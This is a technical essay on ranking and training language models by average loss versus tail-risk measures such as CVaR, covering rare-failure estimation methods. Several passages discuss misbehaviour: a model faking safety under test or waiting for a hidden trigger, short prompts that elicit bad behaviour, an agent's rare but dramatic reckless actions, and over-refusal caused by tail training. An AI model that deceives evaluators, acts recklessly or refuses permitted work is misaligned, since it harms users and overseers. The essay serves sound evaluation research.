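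Grading errors by severity instead of pass/fail may matter even more. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 open models on 10,000 factual questions and graded their errors from 0 to 4. Gemma 3 4B gave wrong answers 55.8% of the time and Mistral Small 24B 56.4%, so Gemma looks slightly better. But Gemma made 371 errors with a severity of 3 or more, and Mistral made 41. The grades are noisy, since the language models that assigned them often disagreed. The paper's main statistic, the slope of each model's severity curve, is less reliable than these counts. The slopes are fitted over different ranges of severity, and the ranking by slope almost disappears when the scale has five levels instead of nine. The example also compares an error rate with a count of severe errors. Averaging the severity grades might have revealed part of the same difference without any tail measure.

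### Why the two rankings usually agree

The worst outcomes are part of the average. If $R_\lambda$ is the average loss outside the tail, then

$$\bar{L} = \lambda\,\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,R_\lambda.$$

In SHARP, the worst 5% of answers account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score and about a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. In Zhou's small toxicity test of one model, the worst tenth of answers accounted for about three quarters of the average.

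A model with a higher CVaR can still have a lower average, but only if its mean score outside the tail is lower by more than $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the gap in CVaR. When the tail fraction $\lambda$ is 5%, this is one nineteenth of the gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CVaR is 0.28 higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so its mean on the other 95% of prompts must be more than 0.015 lower. It is 0.03 lower (0.27 against 0.30), so Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the better (lower) average.

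That is a small advantage, and the required advantage shrinks with the tail fraction. At 1%, one ninety-ninth of the gap is enough. Reversals are therefore easy to construct in theory, but they are rare in SHARP because, in 54 of the 55 pairs, the model that does worse on its own worst 5% of prompts also does worse on the rest.

CVaR can't reverse the order given by the average when losses are pass/fail (though it can produce ties), when every model's failures fit inside the tail, or when one model's losses have the same distribution as another's multiplied by a constant. More generally, a reversal is impossible when one model's CVaR is at least as low as the other's at every tail fraction, a relation economists call *second-order stochastic dominance*. The average is the CVaR at a tail fraction of 100%, so that model's average is also at least as low.

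Average and worst-case scores are likely to rank two models differently when losses have many levels, the tail fraction is smaller than the failure rate, and one model fails often but mildly while the other fails rarely but badly. SHARP meets the first two conditions, but the third probably has little chance to occur because each prompt calls for a single written answer to a sensitive question. Agents that can delete files or enter other people's systems can cause a much wider range of harm. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's reckless actions as having become rarer but more dramatic, which fits the third condition well. The close agreement in SHARP is therefore weak evidence about agents.

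### Two earlier attempts to replace the average

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM built a ranking method based on stochastic dominance in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024). They compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality scores into one number per answer. Real models seldom dominate each other completely, so the researchers measured how far each model was from dominating each rival and ranked the models by the average. Flan-T5 came close to last under this method but sixth by mean win rate, which many leaderboards used at the time.

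This result is based on win rates, not average scores, though it is sometimes cited as evidence against averages. A win rate measures how often a model beats its rivals, regardless of the margin. Suppose a model has a loss of 0 on 60% of prompts and 100 on the rest, while its rival always has a loss of 1. The first model wins 60% of the time, but its average loss is 40 times as high. Average scores might also have put Flan-T5 near the bottom.

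In SHARP, Abhishek and colleagues also ranked the eleven models on each prompt separately and averaged the ranks, which gives the same order as a mean win rate. This order reverses three pairs from the ranking by average loss, while CVaR reverses one.

Nitsure and colleagues also ranked five models by toxicity. They got the same order whether they based dominance on VaR at every level or on CVaR at every level. Grading the prompt together with the answer, instead of the answer alone, moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second.

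In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) tested 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, to choose between them. They ran Flan-T5-XXL with each one on 3,500 user queries. Another model scored the answers for helpfulness, and a classifier scored them for toxicity. The researchers required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity, which is a limit on VaR. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke the limit on new queries. An answer at the edge of its toxicity tail told a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. With the most helpful system prompt that met the limit, the model refused the same request.

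That experiment compares average helpfulness with the tail of toxicity. A limit on average toxicity might have excluded the same system prompt, so the result doesn't show that the average and the tail of a single loss rank prompts differently. A second experiment, on summaries of patients' medical questions, does use a single loss. The system prompt with the best average summaries differed from the best one that met a limit on the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of how unequally the losses are spread. But the Gini coefficient doesn't measure the worst cases, because a system prompt that produced equally poor summaries for everyone would get a perfect score.

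### Ranking models and passing a limit

Developers often have to decide whether a single model is safe enough to release. Abhishek and colleagues recommend using SHARP for this decision, by rejecting any model whose CVaR is above a chosen limit.

The two standards can disagree about whether a model passes even if they rank every model identically. If one evaluator requires an average log-risk of at most 0.6 and another requires a CVaR of at most 3, five of the eleven models pass the first test and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes the second. The evaluators disagree about four models, even though the two rankings agree almost perfectly.

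The first evaluator could match the second's decisions by lowering the limit on the average to anywhere between 0.16 and 0.44, but only for models that both have already tested. CVaR is about 11 times the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about four times for Llama 3.1 405B. A new model with an average of 0.3 would have a CVaR of 1.2 at the lower ratio and about 3.2 at the higher one, so its average doesn't determine whether it meets a CVaR limit of 3.

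Setting a limit also requires more of the severity scale than ranking models does. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as meaningful only for comparison, so we don't know how much real harm a CVaR of 3 represents. Small technical choices can also decide whether a model passes. The researchers tried three settings for how much the harshest judge counts. The CVaR ranking was the same each time, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's CVaR was 3.47, 3.50 and 3.54. It would meet a limit of 3.5 at the first two settings (the middle value is 3.499 before rounding) and fail at the third. Sampling error near the limit is larger than these differences.

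Graders that understate severe harm cause a similar problem. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents a method for keeping the CVaR of toxicity below a limit when a machine does the grading. In its data, the scores that stood in for human judgment had a heavier tail than the machine's scores. If a grader halves the worst losses of every model, the CVaR ranking stays the same, but a model that should fail can pass. The researchers set their limits by removing the most toxic answers and calculating the CVaR of the rest, which was about 0.81 after removing 1% and about 0.14 after removing 20%. These limits describe what the model already does, so an evaluator still needs a separate reason to call such a limit acceptable.

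Developers can also set a minimum score for each kind of harm. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the six best models gave safe answers more than 83% of the time on average, but none did so even half the time on privacy and impersonation. A rule requiring at least 50% in every category would reject all six. In *DeepSight* (2026), a test of 14 models on nine serious risks, overall scores differ by at most about 13 points, but five models score below 5% on resisting manipulation.

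An evaluation can use both a tail limit and an average. Zollo and colleagues suggest first removing every option that breaks the limit, then choosing the remaining option with the best average performance. The limit changes the choice only if the option with the best average fails it. In SHARP, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has both the lowest average and the lowest CVaR, so a CVaR limit below 1.69 would reject all eleven models, and any other limit would leave Sonnet 4.5 as the choice.

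## Can rare failures be measured well enough to be weighted?

To weight a failure sensibly, an evaluator needs some idea of how often it occurs. Plain sampling is enough for failures that affect one answer in a few thousand. Several newer methods can estimate much rarer failures from far fewer answers than plain sampling would need, but they rely on assumptions that evaluators can check only where failures are common enough to count.

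### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of answers, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A test of $n$ answers with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate.

If a model gives 10,000 answers without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. Model B, which fails on 0.01% of prompts, would show no failures in 37% of such tests. With a loss of 150 per failure, a 0.03% failure rate would mean an average loss of 0.045, more than twice Model A's 0.02.

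A few failures give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Evaluators would need about 360,000 answers from each model to show that model B's average of 0.015 is lower than model A's 0.02, with a gap of twice its standard error.

CVaR uses only the answers in the tail, so in a test with 1,000 answers, CVaR over the worst 1% is based on ten. How much this reduces precision depends on how the losses are distributed. If all the failures fit inside the tail, CVaR is the overall average multiplied by a constant, so it has the same percentage error. But if losses follow an exponential distribution, with many small losses and steadily fewer large ones, estimating CVaR over the worst 1% to within 10% takes about six times as many answers as estimating the average equally precisely.

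A CVaR calculated from a sample also tends to be too low. An evaluator who applies Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula uses the threshold that gives the lowest total for the sampled answers, and the true VaR would give a total at least as high.

### False alarms in a small tail

Suppose a grader wrongly gives a loss of 150 to one in every 1,000 harmless answers. Out of 10,000 answers from Model B, about ten would be false alarms and one would be a real failure. The false alarms would raise B's CVaR over the worst 1% from 1.5 to about 16.5. Model A would also get about ten false alarms, which would raise its CVaR from 1 to about 15.6, so grading errors would account for most of both scores.

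False alarms also raise the averages, to 0.167 for A and 0.165 for B. Evaluators could subtract the false alarms if they knew the exact false-alarm rate. But if their estimate were off by a tenth, the error would be as large as B's whole failure rate. One wrong verdict in 1,000 may also be optimistic, since Larsen's verdicts changed far more often than that even at temperature 0.

Rare false alarms are easy to correct, because people can read all eleven answers that the grader gave a loss of 150. Missed failures are harder to correct, because people would have to read thousands of the other 9,989 answers to find one.

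### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues use the small failure probabilities of seemingly safe prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They first convert each prompt failure probability $p$ into an *elicitation score*,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which spreads out the small probabilities. They then look at the share of prompts that exceed each score. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, predicts that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line near the top. If one prompt in $n$ has a score above $\psi_n$, then

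$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution with this tail shape. If one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%, then each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the logarithm of $p$ on this line. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore exceed 10%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 32%.

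To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The rival log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

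| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt's failure probability, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst prompt's failure probability, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a high failure probability, average error | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 requests, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, even though the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A minority of very bad misses must therefore account for much of the average. The lower share of underestimates also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

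Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

The method needs at least ten prompts with a failure probability above zero, and the fitted line can shift a lot if those ten are unusual. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same population as the test prompts, which isn't true when attackers adapt their prompts to the model. The blog post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* adds that the straight line may reflect how harmfulness varies between prompts in a dataset more than how one model's answers vary in a given situation. A line fitted to one set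 of prompts may therefore not fit another.

### Oversampling failures and correcting for it

Evaluators can also test more of the prompts that are likely to cause trouble and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If $P$ is the prompt distribution in real use, $Q$ is the one in the test, and $\ell(x)$ is the expected loss on prompt $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\ell(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\ell(x)\right].$$

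Suppose that 1% of real prompts are hard and that a model fails on 5% of those and on none of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten hard ones and probably no failures. Suppose an evaluator instead tests 500 hard prompts and 500 easy ones and finds 25 failures. The raw failure rate is 2.5%, 50 times the true rate. But hard prompts make up 50% of the test and only 1% of real use, so each failure gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. The corrected rate is $25 \times 0.02 / 1{,}000 = 0.05\%$, the true rate. This estimate is about as precise as one from 50,000 random prompts.

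The same weights work for CVaR. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the evaluator multiplies each answer's excess over the threshold by that answer's weight, then finds the best threshold as before. A deliberately difficult test can therefore give an unbiased average or a usable CVaR, as long as the evaluator knows how common each kind of prompt is in real use.

This method works less well when the model fails where the evaluator didn't expect it to. Suppose the model also fails on one easy prompt in 10,000. A test with 500 easy prompts will miss this 95% of the time and give a rate that is slightly too low. In the remaining cases, a failure on an easy prompt gets a weight of 1.98 and adds about 0.2 percentage points, four times the rest of the estimate, which makes the total far too high. The estimates are right only on average. If the test leaves out a kind of prompt, no weight can correct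 for it. OpenAI's replayed conversations, for example, can't reveal failures that no old conversation can provoke.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. They keep one prompt fixed and estimate how often the model answers it harmfully. To get more harmful answers, they make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability.

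The unsafe version must stay close to the original, or a few answers will get enormous weights. Angell and colleagues therefore consider versions that mix the two models' word choices, or that use the unsafe model for only the first part of an answer. They try different settings on 10% of the prompts and keep the setting that should give the most stable estimates.

Evaluations need to estimate the probability of a harmful answer because one try per request can miss many failures. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Importance sampling matched plain sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

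Angell and colleagues could check their method only against plain sampling with 10,000 answers, and they left out prompts for which that sampling found no failures. For one request, they estimate that Phi-4 has a failure probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by counting failures. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, and the grader's mistakes can make its estimates wrong.

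A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to similar prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to trick anyone, failure probabilities often changed by several powers of ten. One rewording raised Qwen2.5 7B's failure probability from 0.02% to 45%. Evaluators therefore need estimates for many prompts to predict harm in real use. Angell and colleagues estimated failure probabilities for 7,725 reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict quite accurately the risk from the worst prompt among the rest.

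Finding rare failures by searching through prompts is harder. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models would produce a particular unlikely next word. Importance sampling over prompts did better than extrapolating from the models' activations. But in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, such searches often find no failing prompt and return an estimate of zero.

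### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A one-in-1,000 event can be the last of three steps that each have a probability of one in ten. *Staged sampling* estimates each step separately:

$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}),$$

where each event $F_j$ is more severe than the one before and can occur only if that one does. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a system called RARETRAP. They measure how often a model writes extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power but aren't otherwise harmful.

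The procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that produce the longest answers. The shortest of those 100 answers sets the first length threshold. The procedure then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts and accepts a change only if the answer stays above the threshold. When there are 1,000 prompts again, it keeps the 100 with the longest answers and sets a higher threshold. It repeats this until the next threshold would reach the target length.

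For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). The thresholds on the way were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached the target. The estimated probability is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.0335\%.$$

This took 3,700 answers. A random sample of the same size would have contained about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

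The 0.0335% applies to prompts built from random numbers, not to prompts from real users. To make small random changes possible, Eshra and colleagues build each prompt from a list of random numbers, which they use to pick 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small language model, called the surrogate. They say the resulting probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

Changing the surrogate changed some results by up to a factor of about 100. Nemotron Nano 9B wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3 0.6B. An evaluator who uses the same surrogate for every model can still compare them on the same prompts, but a different surrogate could change their order. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their estimates against plain sampling and found good agreement, but they make no claim about accuracy for much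 rarer events.

Staged sampling also needs a severity scale with many levels, because a pass/fail grade doesn't show when a prompt is getting closer to a failure. Answer length works well as a scale because every answer has a length. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees a particular password, a prompt with half the password may look no worse than any other, so staged sampling can't select the prompts that are closer to the failure.

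Parulekar and Liu run the stages on a model's internal activations instead of its prompts, and measure how close each set of activations comes to producing the rare word. In models with one and four layers, their method was more accurate than the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model might prefer such a cautious estimate, but it is less suitable for comparing two models, since it may overestimate one more than the other.

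### Estimating a failure without finding one

All of these methods need prompts or answers that fail, or at least come close. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the model, even if nobody can find an input that causes one.

Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all unusually strong at once. If each is strong on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. A search would almost certainly never find such an input, but the probability is easy to calculate. However, the result depends on the features being independent. If a single cause switched on all 20 together, the probability would be 1%.

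One version of the proposal starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the distribution of activations after each layer, up to the detector's output. The Alignment Research Center considers this version fundamentally flawed. In its example, a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the two results match, which they always do. A method that keeps only an approximate description of each layer loses the connection between the two calculations, so it treats the results as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

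The main reason to estimate the probability of rare failures is that a model might pretend to be safe when it suspects a test. It might make a mistake and reveal itself only once in a trillion inputs, too rarely for any search to find, but still far more often than an honest model would do the same thing by accident. A rough estimate of the probability could therefore be enough to tell the two apart. This works only if the detector has some chance of recognising the catastrophe and its false alarms are rarer than the model's mistakes. It also fails if the model is waiting for an input that the testers don't know about and can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

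In early experiments, the Alignment Research Center did not beat importance sampling. In 2025 it adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, as described in its *Competing with sampling*. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains the conjecture behind this goal, which is that a method that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success for sufficiently wide networks of one simple type and includes a demonstration with low probabilities. But those networks have random parameters rather than learned ones, so developers can't yet use the result to test a chatbot.

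### Keeping the tail below a limit

A developer who can't measure a model's tail risk precisely may still be able to keep it below a limit by filtering the model's answers. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* does this for CVaR and other distortion risk measures. The model writes a set of answers to each of several thousand prompts, and both people and a machine grader score them for harm. The developer then chooses a cut-off and discards every answer that the machine scored at or above it. The loss on a prompt is the worst human score among the remaining answers, or 0 if none remain.

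Lowering the cut-off can only reduce this loss. The developer starts with the strictest cut-off and relaxes it as long as a 95% upper confidence limit on the CVaR stays within the target. In use, the system samples answers until one passes the filter, or declines to reply.

The guarantee holds whatever the quality of the model or the machine grader, but a bad grader requires a stricter cut-off, so the system must sample more answers for each reply. The guarantee assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the ones people scored. The 95% confidence level is approximate, and becomes exact only as the number of scored prompts grows toward infinity.

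Other versions of the method work for any number of prompts but give more conservative limits. With 6,000 prompts, one version treats the worst 1.75% as having the highest possible loss, so it can't give a useful limit for the worst 1%. The experiments covered nothing rarer than the worst 10%, and they used a toxicity classifier instead of human raters. A failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts, like Model B's, would probably not appear among 6,000 prompts, and no method of this kind can set a cut-off for a harm missing from its data.

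### Spending a limited budget on the tail

A test run of an agent may take many steps, and most runs never reach the step where things go wrong. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the evaluator can restart the system at any step. The evaluator first runs a small pilot test to estimate how much the randomness at each step affects the final CVaR, then divides the rest of the budget among the steps in proportion to these effects. If the effects at two steps have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the second step gets three quarters of the budget, and the expected squared error is a fifth lower than with an even split.

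Bourigault and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the error approaches that of the best possible way to divide it. But if a small pilot misses a rare disaster, the evaluator gives too little of the budget to the step that causes it. A safer version divides half the budget among the steps according to how often the system reaches each one. In the limit, its squared error is at most twice the best possible. The proofs hold for a fixed system with a limited number of states, and they don't cover failures that become rarer as the budget grows.

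When Phi-4-mini answered and reviewed financial questions in six steps, the safer version of the method had 29% to 64% of the squared error of complete runs with the same amount of compute. With Qwen3 4B, in a shorter version of the task, complete runs were more accurate. On many of these questions, Qwen's error rate was below the tail fraction of 10%, and Bourigault and colleagues prove that the best split for CVaR is then the same as for the average. Evaluators should therefore compare the failure rate with the tail fraction before using a method designed for tails.

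### Why not look for the worst possible prompt?

Each of these methods estimates a tail for a particular set of prompts or answers. The worst behaviour on any possible prompt is a poor target, although using it would avoid the need to choose a set, because Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, every model fails.

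They describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, where the ill-behaved part has a small weight $\alpha$. A prompt changes these weights. If it consists of sentences that the ill-behaved part would be more likely to write, the model continues as if that part were the author. Let $\beta$ measure how strongly an average sentence of this kind favours the ill-behaved part. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved part, to within $\epsilon$ on a scale from −1 to 1, and that this prompt needs a length of only

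$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences. With $\alpha$ equal to one in a billion, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about five sentences. If training makes the ill-behaved part 1,000 times rarer, the attacker needs only one or two more. Sampling 100 answers and keeping the best one adds about one sentence.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that the ill-behaved part stays bad after every possible prompt. A model that can start badly and then correct itself may not meet these assumptions. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B by training another copy to behave badly and using it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved part. Prompts of about three sentences from this copy brought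 out the bad behaviour, which was close to what the theory predicted.

If the assumptions hold even roughly, a score for the worst possible prompt will be about equally bad for a careless model and a careful one, so it can't rank them. CVaR avoids this problem because it can increase a prompt's weight only by a limited factor. Wolf and colleagues note that it takes a longer prompt to make a better-aligned model go wrong, so limiting prompt length could in theory protect it. For deliberate attacks, evaluators can therefore compare models by how long a prompt and how many attempts it takes to make them fail.

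## Which training objectives are correct under each standard?

Developers can use an average or a tail measure to train a model as well as to test it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a number, the training objective. An objective $J$ is *correct* for an evaluation standard $\rho$ if every model with the lowest $J$ also has the lowest $\rho$:

$$\arg\min_M J(M) \subseteq \arg\min_M \rho(M).$$

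Here $M$ ranges over all models that training could produce. Whether an objective is correct depends only on its best solution, which training rarely reaches, so an incorrect objective sometimes produces a better model than a correct one.

### Training for the average

Minimising the average loss on a random sample of real prompts is correct for the prevalence-weighted average, because the objective and the standard are the same quantity apart from sampling error. Each update also takes little compute, because the average gradient on a small random batch is an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all use. A developer who trains on a hand-built set of prompts minimises the average under that set's distribution instead, and has to correct for this by weighting each prompt by $P(x)/Q(x)$, its probability in real use divided by its probability in the set.

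Most chatbots also go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

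Without the penalty, this objective is correct for the average standard if the reward is the loss with its sign reversed and the training prompts have the same frequencies as in real use. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't fully determine such a reward, because in the usual model of people's choices, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A reward model that added 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. The average standard would still rank chatbots in the same order, because the extra 10 raises every chatbot's expected reward by the same amount. But it can move the prompt out of the worst 1%, so a developer who trains on CVaR across prompts needs rewards that are comparable between prompts.

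The KL penalty changes the best solution. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on a formula for that solution, which Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, extend to single tokens:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

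The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and that harmful answers have a reward of −1 and all others a reward of 0. The optimal model gives harmful answers about once in a million responses with $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.75% of the time with $\beta = 1$. Without a penalty it would never give them, so the penalised objective isn't strictly correct for the average. Developers accept this because the reward model makes mistakes, and because a model that moves far from its starting point can lose some reasoning ability.

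### Training on the tail

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns CVaR into a training objective. The developer lowers

$$J(\theta, c) = c + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L_\theta - c,\,0)\big]$$

by adjusting both the model's parameters $\theta$ and the threshold $c$. If the loss on each prompt changes smoothly with the parameters, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{L_\theta > c\}\,\nabla_\theta L_\theta\big].$$

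The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{L_\theta > c\}$ is 1 for losses above the threshold $c$ and 0 for all others, so only the worst examples affect the update. With a tail fraction of 1%, more than 70% of 32-prompt batches contain no such example and therefore give the developer no information about how to change the model.

In reinforcement learning, the loss of a finished answer is fixed, and training changes how likely the model is to write it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the gradient for this case. Written with losses and without the KL penalty, it amounts to

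$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,\,0)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Each update makes the answers in the tail less likely, in proportion to how far their losses exceed the threshold. The threshold rises if more than a fraction $\lambda$ of answers have losses above it and falls if fewer do.

Liu and colleagues use a small network to predict a separate threshold for each prompt. Their objective therefore takes the CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, then averages over prompts. This avoids comparing rewards between prompts, because adding 10 to every reward for a prompt raises that prompt's threshold by 10 and leaves the same answers in the tail.

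But scoring the worst answers to each prompt is a different standard from CVaR over prompts. At a tail fraction of 1%, it gives Model C a score of 1 and Model D a score of 0.01, because C fails some of the time on every prompt, while D fails on only 1% of prompts. CVaR over prompts reverses these scores. A developer who cares about the worst prompts but trains on the worst answers to each prompt could therefore end up with the wrong model.

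### When one model is best by both standards

If training can fit the model to each prompt separately and every answer has a fixed loss, the best model gives each prompt the answer with the lowest loss. No other model has a lower loss on any prompt, so none has a better score on any measure that satisfies monotonicity, including the average, VaR, CVaR and the maximum.

A model can have the lowest average loss only if it gives a best answer to every prompt that occurs in use, so under these conditions the average is a correct objective for every monotone measure. CVaR isn't a correct objective for the average, even here. Suppose 1% of prompts have no answer with a loss below 5. At a tail fraction of 1%, no model can have a CVaR below 5. A model with a loss of 5 on those prompts and 4 on all the others reaches that minimum, although better answers to the others may be available. From then on,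 CVaR training works only on the 1% of prompts it can't improve.

For classifiers that are simply right or wrong, the agreement doesn't require fitting each case separately. As in pass/fail tests, a lower error rate never gives a higher CVaR, so the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR. *Boosted CVaR Classification* shows that if the lowest achievable error rate is below the tail fraction, the two objectives have the same best classifiers. The result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* implies that the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also does best against an opponent with a limit on the total change, so choosing a classifier for its error against that opponent gains nothing either.

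This result may not hold for a classifier that makes some choices at random. Suppose a developer has ten classifiers, each of which fails on a different 1% of cases, and picks one at random for each case. The combined system fails a tenth of the time on 10% of cases, so its average error is still 1%, but its expected loss on the worst 1% of cases falls from 1 to 0.1. The developer has only spread the same number of errors over more cases, which makes a system like Model D more like Model C.

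### When prompts compete

A real model can't treat every prompt separately, because a change that improves its answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. Suppose a developer must choose one level of caution $a$, from 0 to 1, for all prompts. On the 95% of prompts that are harmless, caution causes needless refusals and a loss of $a$. On the 5% that are dangerous, too little caution causes harm and a loss of $10(1-a)$.

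| Objective | Best level of caution | Average loss | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Training on CVaR reduces the tail loss by 91% but raises the average loss by 82%. The whole increase comes from over-refusal, where the model refuses requests it should have answered. If the model could recognise the dangerous prompts, it could refuse those and answer the rest, and both losses would fall to 0. If tail training causes many refusals, a developer may therefore gain more from teaching the model to distinguish the prompts than from tuning the tail fraction.

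The standards can also disagree about a single prompt if the same answer doesn't always have the same result. Suppose telling people with a certain headache to rest has a loss of 0 in 95% of cases and 10 in the other 5%, while sending everyone to a doctor always has a loss of 1. Advising rest has a lower average loss (0.5 against 1) but a higher CVaR over the worst 5% of cases (10 against 1). More information about each patient would help here, unlike more training on the same information.

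The KL penalty is another source of disagreement. It makes the best solution partly random, so the losses vary even when each answer has a fixed loss.

### Why tail training distorts probabilities

A model often has to state how likely something is, for example that a drug will cause a side effect. Developers usually train such forecasts with *log loss*. If the model forecasts a probability $q$, its loss is $-\ln q$ when the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it doesn't. Suppose the event happens in 10% of cases and the model can't tell which. The average loss is

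$$-0.1\ln q - 0.9\ln(1-q),$$

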